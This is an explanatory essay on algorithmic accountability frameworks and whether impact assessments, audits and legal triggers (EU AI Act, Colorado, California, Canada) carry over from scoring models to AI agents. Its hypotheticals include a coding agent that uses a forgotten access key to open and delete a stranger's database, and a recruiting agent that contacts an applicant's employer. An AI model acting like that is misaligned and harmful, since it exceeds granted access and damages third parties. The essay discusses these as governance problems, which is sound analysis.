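# Algorithmic accountability frameworks and whether they transfer from predictive models to AI agents

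## What accountability asks for, and what changes when a system acts

Algorithmic accountability is the practice of making people and organisations answer for what their computer systems do to others. Its fairly standard instruments are impact assessments, technical documentation, audits, logs, human oversight, and redress for people a system has wrongly harmed. An impact assessment is a structured forecast, made before a system is used, of whom it may harm, how badly, and what its owner will do about it. Regulators, researchers and companies developed these instruments mainly for software that scores, ranks or classifies people.

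Companies now also use AI agents, which carry out tasks themselves, such as sending messages, changing files and booking appointments. In a 2025 survey of more than 500 technology leaders, 48% were already deploying or adopting such systems, according to *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns*, a trade-press article in Compare the Cloud about a policy brief from the ACM, a professional society for computing. "Deploying or adopting" can include pilot projects, so the figure probably overstates actual use. But it is high enough to make it a practical question which of the instruments still work on a system that acts.

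### Accountability as a relation

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify what it did, the forum can question the actor and judge the answer, and the actor may face consequences. People often use "accountable" more loosely, as praise for well-run institutions, and that makes it hard to check whether anyone is accountable. Bovens lists seven conditions that an accountability relationship must meet, which can be grouped into five parts: an actor, a forum, an account, a judgement and a consequence.

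The consequence is the part of accountability that is often missing. For Bovens, the possibility of a consequence separates being held to account from volunteering information, even if no consequence follows. The consequence need not be a fine or come from the forum itself. Ombudsmen in many countries cannot impose sanctions but still get people compensated. Transparency alone does not meet the definition, because publishing information does not oblige any particular body to examine it. *Transparent to whom* (2018) makes the same point about algorithms, arguing that nobody can hold them accountable without a critical audience.

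Bovens also treated accountability as retrospective: the actor answers after the fact. This has an odd implication for impact assessments, which organisations write before they switch anything on. By his definition an assessment is not yet accountability. It becomes part of it when a forum later compares the forecast with what happened and asks the organisation to explain the gap. (Bovens did allow that the line is thin in practice, and that the prospect of having to answer helps to prevent misconduct.)

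*What to account for when accounting for algorithms*, a literature review by Maranke Wieringa (2020), is the standard application of these ideas to software. She collected 242 articles from 2008 to 2018, picked out 93 as central, and sorted them under headings taken from Bovens: the actor, the forum, the relationship between them, the account and its criteria, and the consequences. Her definition, which *Algorithmic Accountability in Context. Socio-Technical Perspectives on Structural Causal Models* (2021) quotes in full, describes a "networked account". Several actors, such as the people who commissioned a system, those who built it and those who use it, each answer for their own part, to different forums and at different stages of the system's life. They owe more than a technical explanation, because a diagram of how a model works does not show a court who thought the model good enough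 to use, or why.

The actor is always a person or an organisation, not the software itself. Wieringa notes that the logic of delegation seems to point to the software, since a civil servant who answers for delegated work may in turn delegate it to a system. But a program has nothing to lose from an unfavourable judgement, so the last of the five parts would be missing. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) insist that calling a system an agent moves no responsibility onto it. They compare the situation with employment, where an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm.

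The main accountability instruments took shape in the 2010s, in disputes over systems that scored people. Amazon built a recruiting system that discriminated against women because its training data came from past hiring in which men were heavily overrepresented. Researchers tested whether targeted advertising facilitated discrimination and ran similar tests on recommendation and face recognition systems. By 2021, when the literature review *Problematic Machine Behavior* was published, this kind of auditing was an established research method. New York City set up a task force to evaluate automated decision systems, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation led to a long argument over whether people have a right to an explanation. From 2015, the Dutch state used a system called SyRI to shortlist welfare recipients for fraud investigations, only in poor neighbourhoods, until a court overturned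 the legislation behind it, partly for its lack of transparency. Critics in these disputes wanted to know how a system arrived at a score, flag or ranking, and which groups it disadvantaged.

### From a score to an action

A predictive model outputs a score, rank or class that a person or another system then uses. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through several steps and uses tools, such as a mailbox or a calendar, to change things outside itself. An action is any step that has an effect outside the system, and a run is everything the agent does between receiving a task and stopping. Current agents often use large language models as what *No One to Blame* (2026) calls "reasoning engines".

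A hypothetical employer receives 2,000 applications a year and licenses a CV-scoring model from a software company. The software company is the provider, the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. The model scores each CV from 0 to 100. A recruiter sorts the applicants by score, reads the top 400 CVs and decides whom to invite.

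A year later the employer replaces the model with a recruiting agent. A manager tells it that four supervisor posts need filling by the end of March. The agent reads the CVs, looks the applicants up online, writes to them with questions, books interviews and sends rejections.

Many systems fall between these two. Suppose the employer had earlier connected the scoring model to its mail system, so that everyone who scored below 60 got a rejection within a minute. The model and its outputs would be the same, but the system as a whole would already be acting on applicants. Australia's Robodebt scheme similarly turned a calculation from averaged income data into debt notices for welfare recipients, without any agent in the modern sense.

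For this reason Chan and colleagues decline to define agency as something a system either has or lacks. They name four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination. Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without anyone specifying how. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it behaves as if designed for a particular quantifiable objective, and long-term planning the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time. Applied to the employer, they come out roughly like this:

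| | Score read by a recruiter | Score wired to automatic rejection | Recruiting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Low | Low | High: the manager states only the goal |
| Directness of impact | Low | High | High |
| Goal-directedness | Low | Low | High: fill the posts by March |
| Long-term planning | None | None | Some: later steps depend on earlier replies |

The middle column already includes much of what people find alarming about agents, which is that nobody checks before something happens. The last column adds the features in the other three rows. Chan and colleagues accordingly present their work as a continuation of research on automated decision-making, extended to systems that are given a task but not told how to do it, and that may work in an open-ended environment over a long period.

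A gradual scale can still have steps that matter for governance. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) sort systems into five types (hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic). They draw a boundary only where a technical difference changes what somebody can do, for example whether a citizen can contest a decision or an auditor can inspect its logic. They also checked a sample of recent, highly cited papers against the typology. In 31% of them, the type of system that motivated the paper differed from the type it studied, and 41% drew conclusions broader than the studied system supported. A finding about "AI accountability" may well rest on evidence about only one kind of system, so it needs checking before anyone relies on it for agents.

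### Five assumptions that agents weaken

The older instruments depend on some facts about scoring systems that were true often enough for nobody to worry about them much.

One is that the system is a stable function. If the employer leaves its scoring model alone, the same CV gets the same score in March and in May. An auditor can therefore test in May the model the recruiter used in March, and can run thousands of trial CVs through it to see how it behaves in general. But the recruiting agent's response to a CV also depends on how the manager worded the task, what the web search returned that day, what the applicant wrote back, and which version of the underlying language model the provider was running. Far more can therefore change between the test and the use than with a predictive model, although predictive models change too, and Wieringa warned against treating an algorithmic system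 as a finished product at any point in its development.

Scores are also easy to list. The CV model can output one of 101 whole numbers, and an assessor can ask what the recruiter does with each range. If the agent takes ten steps per applicant and chooses from five kinds of action at each, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible sequences, even before counting differences in what the messages say. This is a consequence of underspecification. The employer bought the agent to avoid having to specify the steps, so the assessor has to forecast the harms of sequences that nobody specified. The assessor can still list the agent's tools (an agent with no access to payments cannot pay anyone), but a list of tools is a much less precise description than a list of outputs.

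An agent can also remove the person between a system's output and its effect. Wieringa distinguishes systems with a human in the loop, which do nothing without a person's consent, from systems with a human on the loop, which proceed unless someone halts them, and systems with no human oversight. The recruiter who reads the model's scores is in the loop, and many accountability mechanisms depend on her because she can overrule the model, give reasons, and answer for the decision. The employer could restore her role by having her approve every rejection the agent proposes, but by then the agent would already have looked up the applicant and written to him. If she had to approve every action instead, at six actions per applicant, she would face 12,000 approvals a year and would be unlikely to read them all.

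The assumption that one organisation is in charge was already doubtful before agents. Organisations often commission systems from third parties, and Rystrøm and colleagues describe an active debate over who should be accountable: the official who relied on an output, the agency that deployed the system or the vendor that built it. An agent involves more parties. One company may supply the language model, another the software around it, and others the job board, the search engine and the calendar, and any of them can alter what the agent does.

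A fatal accident in Arizona shows how hard it then becomes to identify the actor. A self-driving Uber test car failed to identify a pedestrian correctly and killed her. The safety driver was distracted, and the manufacturer's emergency braking was off because it interfered with the self-driving system. *Algorithmic Accountability in Context* draws three causal diagrams of the event. In one, the driver could influence the car's path directly. In another, she could do so only through the software. In the third, she could not influence it at all, so she is not among the parties who can be accountable. The paper concludes that formal analysis cannot settle who is accountable, because people first have to agree on a causal model and a definition of accountability. For the recruiting agent, the equivalent dispute would be over who could have stopped a given message, and the evidence may be split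 among four companies.

The remaining assumption is that harm shows up in aggregate statistics. The usual measure of discrimination in selection is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If the CV model puts forward 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70, and someone has to explain the gap. Suppose the agent finds a court report about a different woman with the same name as an applicant, writes to the applicant's current employer to ask about it, and rejects her. The applicant may lose her current job, but the impact ratio only falls from 0.70 to about 0.697, because 209 women go forward instead of 210.

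Harm can also be too spread out to see. Chan and colleagues discuss systemic and delayed harms, in which each action looks inconsequential but the total is destructive. They cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to rising rents across the United States. Similarly, if many employers ran the same recruiting agent and it kept passing over the same people, no employer could tell from its own figures that those people weren't getting interviews anywhere.

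### A test of transfer

None of this means that an instrument built for predictive models is useless on agents. To find out, four questions need asking about each one:

- Does it still cover what causes the harm?
- Does it measure that validly?
- Does it deliver the evidence in time for someone to use it?
- Does it reach a person or organisation that has to answer?

In Bovens's terms, the first three concern the quality of the account, and the last concerns whether there is a forum whose judgment can lead to consequences. An instrument can pass some and fail others.

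Suppose the employer keeps its yearly audit of selection rates after switching to the agent. The audit's coverage is partial, because it detects a pattern of rejecting women more often than men but misses the letter to the applicant's current employer. Its results are also less valid. Some applicants stop replying when the agent asks them something intrusive, and if the employer records them as withdrawn, they may never enter the calculation. A year's figures may also mix several versions of the agent and so describe none of them. A yearly audit is fast enough to correct a standing bias but too slow to recall a letter. It does still point to the employer, an organisation that a regulator or a court can question if it chooses to. It would be sensible to keep the audit for group disparities, fix how it treats withdrawals, and find another check for single harmful actions.

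### Three positions in the debate

Some hold that the existing frameworks suffice. The European Commission takes roughly this view of EU law, whose definitions it considers wide enough to cover agents. A good argument for this view is that Bovens's definition doesn't mention technology, and a regulator can demand an explanation from an employer whether the employer used a spreadsheet, a scoring model or an agent. This argument shows that somebody owes an account, but not that they will have the evidence to give one, which the weakened assumptions make less likely.

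Others think the frameworks fail once agents connect to other agents and to services that different organisations run. If the recruiting agent arranges an interview with an applicant's own scheduling agent and something goes wrong, each side holds only part of the record and neither may be able to explain what happened. *No One to Blame* describes AI systems as changing from predictable tools into autonomous actors whose behaviour may no longer be fully controllable. According to Compare the Cloud, the ACM brief finds that two official responses from 2026 leave accountability questions open: the White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and the guidance on agentic AI from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five allied agencies. But a lack of full control does not mean that nobody is at fault. Chan and colleagues accept that developers lack full control over such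 systems and treat this as a reason to anticipate harm, since someone still chose to build and deploy them.

The third position is that the frameworks were already weak for predictive models, and much evidence supports it. Many of the scholars Wieringa reviewed complained that there were no adequate supervisory authorities, though most didn't specify what such authorities should look like. She also reports that freedom of information requests often run into exemptions, and that assessments made in advance are always limited because nobody can foresee everything that will happen while a system is in use. SyRI was in use for years before a court stopped it. This matters for interpreting the results of the four questions, because an audit that fails to reach anyone who has to answer for the recruiting agent shows a problem of transfer only if the same audit did reach someone when the employer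 was using the CV model.

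## Deciding which rules cover an agent and who holds each duty

Before anyone can assess, document or audit an agent, they have to establish which laws apply to it and which of the companies behind it must do what those laws require. For predictive models, it was usually easy to work out which laws applied, because legislators tied most AI-specific duties to decisions about people in listed fields such as hiring or lending, and a company normally buys a scoring model for one such decision. An agent may take hundreds of actions in a run, and many of them involve no decision about a person.

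As a third hypothetical system, alongside the CV-scoring model and the recruiting agent, suppose the employer's IT department runs a coding agent and tells it to clear out old test data. The agent finds a forgotten access key in a configuration file, uses it to open a database, treats the contents as test data and deletes them. The database belongs to a logistics company that has never dealt with the employer.

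### The EU trigger: what the provider intended

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission thinks the Act covers them. The Commission's question-and-answer page, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, explains why. The Act regulates AI systems, which infer from their input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. It also regulates general-purpose models, the large models on which many different applications run. An agent typically contains at least one such model and usually has an interface, which makes the whole an AI system, so both sets of rules apply. The page calls the Commission's regulatory thinking on agents "only preliminary".

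In *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a legal analysis for companies that provide agents, Nannini, Smith and colleagues agree that agents meet every element of the definition. For example, the phrase "varying levels of autonomy" covers both agents that ask before each step and agents that never ask. Nannini and colleagues are more worried about the technical standards meant to turn the Act into engineering requirements. The drafts they examined left out agents that delegate to other agents, build up memory across sessions, or find new tools while running.

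Meeting the definition brings few duties by itself, because the Act's heaviest requirements apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, or because its use appears in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas that include employment, education, credit and law enforcement. Whether a system falls under Annex III depends on its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) define this as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider classifies its own system, and national authorities supervise the classification.

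The CV-scoring model is a clear example of a high-risk system, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview page includes CV-sorting software among its examples. According to *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's summary of the draft guidelines, a system that gives candidates suitability scores can be high-risk even if a human, such as the recruiter here, makes the final hiring decision. Human involvement can only help a provider argue for an exemption, for instance because the system does a narrow procedural or preparatory task. But the exemption isn't available to systems that profile people, and it is hard to describe scoring an applicant from her CV as anything other than profiling.

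The recruiting agent has the same purpose, so it is high-risk too. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, its provider could not avoid this by splitting it into separate components for searching the web, ranking applicants and writing emails. The Commission treats several systems as one if together they materially influence an individual decision, and it explicitly extends this to agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A component can be excluded if it is genuinely separable and doesn't feed into the decision, as might be true of a tool that only books meeting rooms.

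General-purpose agents are harder to classify. An office assistant may not be designed for hiring, but any manager can give it a folder of CVs. In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues listed whether the Act's recruitment entry covers such a product as an open question. The draft guidelines published a month later mostly resolve it. If the provider's materials present the agent as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise.

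If the provider clearly excludes hiring in all its materials and the employer uses the assistant for hiring anyway, the employer may have changed the intended purpose. Under Article 25 of the Act, it can then take on the provider's obligations, including technical documentation for a system it did not build. The same use of the same agent can therefore leave either company with the heaviest duties, depending on how the provider's sales material is worded.

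The European Commission published the guidelines on 19 May 2026, and its publication page lists them as a draft. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software vendor, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard says that national authorities are expected to follow them.

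### What already applies

The high-risk duties have not started. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed their start for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records two missed deadlines in 2025 and only one published standard for high-risk systems by then. The new dates do not depend on the standards, so Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on another extension.

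The same article describes a transitional rule that affects predictive models and agents differently. A high-risk system that reaches the market before the start date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities must eventually comply either way. A CV-scoring model sold in 2026 and left unchanged might therefore never have to meet the high-risk duties. An agent's provider is more likely to replace the language model or add tools, and so lose the exemption, but it isn't settled which of those changes would count as significant.

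Some rules already apply to the recruiting agent. Since February 2025 the AI Act has prohibited emotion recognition in the workplace, with limited exceptions, which would matter if the agent analysed video interviews. Since 2 August 2026 it has also required that people be told when they interact with an AI system. This requirement applies to the agent because it writes to applicants, whereas the CV-scoring model never interacted with them. Nannini and colleagues argue that the duty extends to anyone who receives an agent's email, which would include an applicant's current employer.

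### American triggers: the decision itself

Whether a US state rule covers a system mostly depends on the decision the system takes part in, whatever its provider intended. The best-known example, which Colorado passed in 2024, covers a system that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", meaning one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to jobs, education, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. The legislature later postponed the act's start from February to June 2026, and lawmakers were still reworking it in 2026. The 2024 wording shows how a rule based on the decision works, but an employer would have to check the text in force.

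California's privacy regulator completed rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025, and businesses already using it for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making about lending, housing, education, employment or health care. They do not apply if a person who knows how to interpret the output reviews it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

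This splits the employer's CV-scoring model in two. The recruiter reads the top 400 CVs and decides for herself, so for those applicants the model arguably doesn't replace her. She never opens the other 1,600, and nothing but the score has settled those applications. (California's civil-rights rules for employers are wider and also cover systems that merely facilitate a human decision, while New York City's hiring law again depends on how far the tool displaces human judgement.)

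| | CV-scoring model | Recruiting agent | Coding agent that deletes a stranger's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex III | Yes | Yes, with its linked parts | No |
| Colorado, 2024 wording | Yes, if the score is a substantial factor | Yes, for invitations and rejections | No |
| California privacy rules | Arguably only for the 1,600 unread CVs | Yes, unless a person properly reviews each decision | No |

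The triggers in the middle column determine only whether a law applies. What the law then requires may be broader or narrower. Once the recruiting agent is high-risk in the EU, its provider has to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from the whole system, which should include the letter to an applicant's current employer. The notice and opt-out that California requires concern the hiring decision, so they would do little about a letter that the agent sends along the way.

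### An action that decides nothing about anyone

The coding agent meets none of the triggers in the table. Deleting a database table does not decide whether anyone gets a job or a loan. Critical infrastructure, including digital infrastructure, is one of the eight EU areas, but that entry covers only systems that the provider intends as safety components. A coding assistant would not become one even if the deleted data had belonged to a power company, because the classification depends on the agent's purpose.

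Other EU laws fill only part of the gap. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software products, and data protection law applies if the deleted table held personal data. The logistics company may also be able to sue for its losses. But Nannini and colleagues conclude that no general EU regime requires in advance that an agent outside the high-risk category be safe for other people in normal use. The general product safety rules probably don't cover standalone software, and cybersecurity law focuses more on attacks against a system than on harm the system causes to other people.

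One part of the AI Act does cover this sort of capability. The European Commission says a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when it designates a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, which obliges the model's provider to assess and reduce that risk. This puts a duty on the company that trained the language model but none on the employer that gave the coding agent a network connection and an instruction to delete things.

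The case for leaving the gap open is reasonable, but it was stronger when software mainly harmed people through decisions about them. The European Commission defends the closed list as a way to keep duties targeted and spare most AI systems an unnecessary burden, and a law triggered by "any action that could damage someone else's property" would cover many harmless scripts. But the harm an agent can do depends largely on which systems it can reach and what it can do there, and none of the triggers in the table measures that. The Commission must review the list every year and can add uses to it, but the Act limits additions to the eight existing areas, and a general coding agent doesn't obviously belong to any of them.

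### Starting from the agent's actions

Nannini and colleagues propose that the provider start instead by listing every external action the agent can take, all the data it can access or generate, every system it connects to and everyone whose rights it can affect. The provider then asks whether each of the agent's tools processes personal data, interfaces with a connected product, publishes or moderates content on a platform, or operates in a regulated sector. Each yes identifies another body of law that applies.

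The recruiting agent needs a mailbox to write to applicants, and a description of the mailbox's purpose would mention only that use. An inventory also covers what else the mailbox makes possible. Unless somebody has restricted the addresses, the agent can write to anyone, including an applicant's current employer, so the employer goes on the list of affected people before anything has gone wrong. Colleagues whose messages are in the same inbox go on the list too, and reading those messages may fall under the EU's rules on the confidentiality of communications as well as data protection law.

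For the coding agent, the inventory would have been more useful than any of the legal triggers. The agent's main tool is a terminal, which can run any command on any system the agent can reach and has credentials for. The person filling in the row for affected people would have to write "unknown". The employer would then know that it cannot say whom the agent might harm, and that it should restrict the terminal or find out more before switching it on.

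The method comes from documentary legal research, and the paper reports no trial on a deployed agent, so nobody knows how complete such inventories turn out to be. Nannini and colleagues call the inventory the provider's foundational task, yet they place the full version at step nine of their twelve-step compliance sequence, long after the provider has classified the system. It would make more sense to do it first, since a provider can hardly judge a general-purpose agent's foreseeable uses without knowing what the agent can do.

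A list of tools can also go out of date, because some agents find and connect to unlisted services while running. Nannini and colleagues accept that a conformity assessment, the check a provider must complete before selling a high-risk system, may then describe an outdated set of tools. The provider can list every tool only if it restricts the agent to an approved set.

### Mapping who can see and change what

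Once the employer knows which laws apply, it still has to work out who must comply with them. For the CV-scoring model, a contract between the software company and the employer could cover most of what mattered. The recruiting agent involves more parties. What each can see depends on contracts and on whose servers the agent runs, so the entries below show only one plausible arrangement for this example.

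| Party | What it can see | What it can change | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider (trained the language model) | Requests sent to its model | The model and its version | Duties for general-purpose models, such as documentation |
| Agent provider (sells the recruiting agent) | Often the whole run | Tools, permissions, standing instructions | Most of the high-risk duties |
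| Deployer (the employer) | Its own mailbox and calendar, plus whatever the provider shows it | Which accounts to connect, whether to use the agent | Correct use, monitoring and human oversight |
| User (the manager) | Progress reports | The wording of the task | No separate role; acts for the employer |
| Tool operator (job board, search engine) | Requests to its own service | What its service returns | Almost none |
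| Affected person (the applicant, her current employer) | Messages received | Their own replies | No duties |

The tool operator's row is the strangest because a search engine that returns a court report about the wrong woman contributes directly to the applicant's rejection, yet its operator provides neither the model nor the agent. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with their suppliers. But Nannini and colleagues point out that this depends on the two companies knowing about each other, and they may not if the agent picked the service during a run.

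The agent provider can also be hard to identify. One company may have written the framework that lets a language model use tools, a second may have put its brand on the result, and the employer may have added its own instructions and accounts. Each must work out separately whether it has become the provider. Nannini and colleagues also warn providers not to rely too heavily on the model developer's documentation, because they must manage risks even if the documentation leaves them out.

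Data protection authorities have been firmer about the deployer's responsibility. The same paper reports that the Spanish authority's February 2026 guidance on agents treats the organisation that deploys an agent and determines its purposes as legally responsible for how it processes personal data, however autonomous the agent is. An applicant can therefore complain to that organisation. The Dutch authority took a similar position the same month.

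### Many hands

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the underlying difficulty in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). When many people contribute to a harm, it becomes hard to say who should answer for it, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. The person closest to the accident often didn't make the decisions that led to it. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programmers, engineers, managers and machine operators all played a part.

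Cooper, Moss, Nissenbaum and colleagues returned to the problem of many hands in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) and argued that machine learning makes it worse. Developers now build on datasets, software toolkits and pre-trained models from other organisations, which may not know where their work ends up. Agents add to the problem because some organisations become involved only during the run. An investigator could have listed the organisations behind the Therac-25 before it treated its first patient, but the list for an agent that chooses its own services isn't complete until the run is over.

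Wieringa's networked account still applies here. The agent provider can answer for giving the recruiting agent an unrestricted mailbox, and the employer can answer for connecting it without checking. Neither party's mistake excuses the other's. A map that assigns each duty to exactly one party can encourage such excuses, because everyone else can point to the party it names.

A mistake in the map can stay hidden for a long time if nothing goes wrong. Sometimes it surfaces when a party has a duty but lacks the power to carry it out. For instance, the employer is supposed to oversee the agent, but only the provider can switch on approval before sending. An employer that wrongly considers itself a deployer may find out when a regulator asks for technical documentation it doesn't have. Sometimes the first sign is a complaint from someone the map left out, such as the logistics company.

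The employer can look for these errors before it starts using the agent. It can pick one possible action, such as the letter to an applicant's current employer, and ask each company on the map what record it would have of the action, whether it could have stopped the action, and who it thinks would have to explain it. If the employer and the provider each expect the other to keep a copy of every message, they can still settle that in the contract.

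## Assessing impact before deployment

Once the employer knows who holds which duty, an assessor has to forecast how the system might affect people, while the employer can still change or drop it. The forecast for the CV-scoring model mostly concerns applicants who get a wrong or unfair score, but for the recruiting agent the assessor first has to predict what the agent will do.

### How the procedure works

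*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) sets out an early and detailed procedure for public agencies. They took the idea partly from environmental law, which requires US federal agencies to evaluate how a proposed action would affect the human environment. They say environmental impact statements haven't solved environmental degradation but are credited with making agencies more sensitive to it and informing the public.

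An agency first publishes its definition of an "automated decision system", which determines what software it will assess. It then describes the system it wants to acquire, including its purpose, reach and timetable. Next it looks for possible inaccuracy, bias and harm to particular communities, and plans how to address them, which should include talking to the people concerned. It also plans how outside researchers will get access once the system is running. People can comment on all of this and challenge an assessment they find inadequate. The agency renews the assessment while the system is in use.

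The agency has to publish its part of the assessment before it commits to the system, while it can still negotiate the contract or reject the system. Reisman and colleagues also want assessments of systems that agencies acquire without buying them. The New Orleans police, for example, received an analytics platform from Palantir for free, which made it less visible to the city council. An employer can also acquire an agent with little notice, as a new feature in office software it already has.

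The comment and challenge stages give the assessment a forum in Bovens's sense. The EU GDPR's data protection impact assessment has no such forum. It applies to companies as well as public bodies, but Reisman and colleagues point out that organisations don't share it with the public and that it has no built-in review by outside researchers. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Rules on Impact Assessment of ADMSs Used by Public Administration* provide for an initial screening to decide which systems need an assessment, followed by an expert audit, publication and complaints.

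### Canada's questionnaire

Canada requires an impact assessment from federal departments that automate all or part of an administrative decision, meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The directive that sets this requirement originally covered services to the public, such as employment insurance, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*. It now covers hiring too, and the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists CV-screening tools among the systems in scope. A federal department using a CV-scoring model like the employer's would therefore have to assess it.

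A team fills in the questionnaire when it starts designing the system. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, from May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, in six areas:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Examples of what the questions cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, vulnerable groups |
| System | 9 | 17 | Capabilities, who developed it |
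| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The decision the system makes or supports |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Rights, health, income, how long effects last, whether they are reversible |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, security classification, measures against bias |

Another 41 questions cover consultation and safeguards, such as audit trails and ways to appeal, and are worth up to 77 points. A department that earns at least 80% of these points deducts 15% from the project's risk score, and one that earns fewer deducts nothing. Suppose a project scores 90 of the 169 risk points, or 53%. If the department earns 62 of the 77 points, the minimum for the deduction, the project's risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%, which puts it one level lower.

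The percentage places the project on one of four levels, and the level determines most of the duties:

| Level | Score | Typical effects of the decision | Outside experts | Who makes the final decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | None | The system may | Assistant deputy minister (draft only) |
| II | 26–50% | Probably reversible, short-term | At least one | The system may | Assistant deputy minister (draft only) |
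| III | 51–75% | Hard to reverse, ongoing | At least one | A person | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible, perpetual | At least two | A person | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The duties in the table come from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* and from a draft revision, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The two agree on these duties, except that the 2023 text requires no approval at the lower levels. The draft also entitles people to an individual explanation if a system at Level II or above contributes to refusing them a benefit or service. The government amended the directive in June 2025 (Government of Canada, *Progress on AI in government*), so a department should check these details against the final wording.

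The department completes the questionnaire again before launch to check that the answers describe the system it built, and publishes the result. It must then review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. One of the published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a system that identifies benefit claims whose recalculation is more likely to change what the claimant receives. The system scored 27 points, with no deduction for safeguards, which placed it at Level II.

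### The questionnaire applied to an agent

The recruiting agent would be in scope because it filters candidates. But some of the questionnaire's rules work poorly for agents. One is to choose the lowest-scoring option when the answer to a question is unknown. This does limited damage with a scoring model, because its owner can find out most of the answers. With an agent, the department often doesn't know whom the system will affect, and saying so lowers the score, which makes the system look safer. Giving unknown answers the highest score instead would be easy, and would also reward departments for finding out.

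Another difficulty with adding up points is that a very bad possible outcome can't by itself put a system on the levels where a person must make the final decision. A project with the maximum score for both impact and decision, and no points elsewhere, would have 60 points, or 36%, which would put it on Level II. Any real project would score some points elsewhere, and one that handles sensitive personal data would score many more.

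The scope guide also excludes emails sent automatically on the basis of defined keywords. This is sensible for a program that forwards messages to the right inbox, but an email can be the most harmful thing the recruiting agent does. Putting the agent on Level III would mean a person decides whom to reject, but it wouldn't obviously stop the agent from emailing an applicant's current employer, because that email isn't the final decision about anyone. The coding agent that deletes a stranger's database would probably need no assessment, since it makes no administrative decision.

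### The EU's fundamental rights assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires some deployers of high-risk systems to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first use. They must describe the process in which they will use the system, how long and how often they will use it, and the groups of people it is likely to affect. They must also describe the specific risks to those groups, the arrangements for human oversight, and what they will do if a risk occurs, including how people can complain. If any of this changes, they must update the assessment.

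The Article 27 assessment is closer to an essay than to Canada's questionnaire. It has no scores or levels, so the deployer can describe an unusual harm, but two assessments are hard to compare. The deployer notifies the market surveillance authority of the result, which makes the authority an accountability forum, but Article 27 provides no public comment period.

The bigger limitation is that the duty to assess impact falls only on public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. A private employer that hires its own staff is not covered, although its recruiting agent is high-risk. The employer would probably still need a data protection assessment because the agent evaluates people from their personal data, and the agent's provider has to manage risks to fundamental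 rights. But neither would necessarily have to assess how the agent, with access to that employer's mailbox, might affect people outside the hiring process.

A city council using the same agent would be covered once the high-risk duties start in December 2027. It would need the inventory of tools and connections discussed above to describe the affected groups properly.

### How well assessments work

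Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* compares impact assessments in environmental protection, human rights, privacy and other fields. It identifies ten components they all share, including a forum, public consultation, a method and a way to connect harms to redress. It finds that no existing algorithmic assessment deals adequately with all ten.

Data & Society's main argument is that an impact differs from a harm. An impact is something that institutions define and measure so that they can act on it. In a hiring system, the impact might be that the algorithm makes more errors about women than about men, while the harm is that a woman unfairly doesn't get the job. An organisation can improve the measured impact without doing much for the people harmed. Data & Society therefore recommends identifying the harms first and then deciding what to measure.

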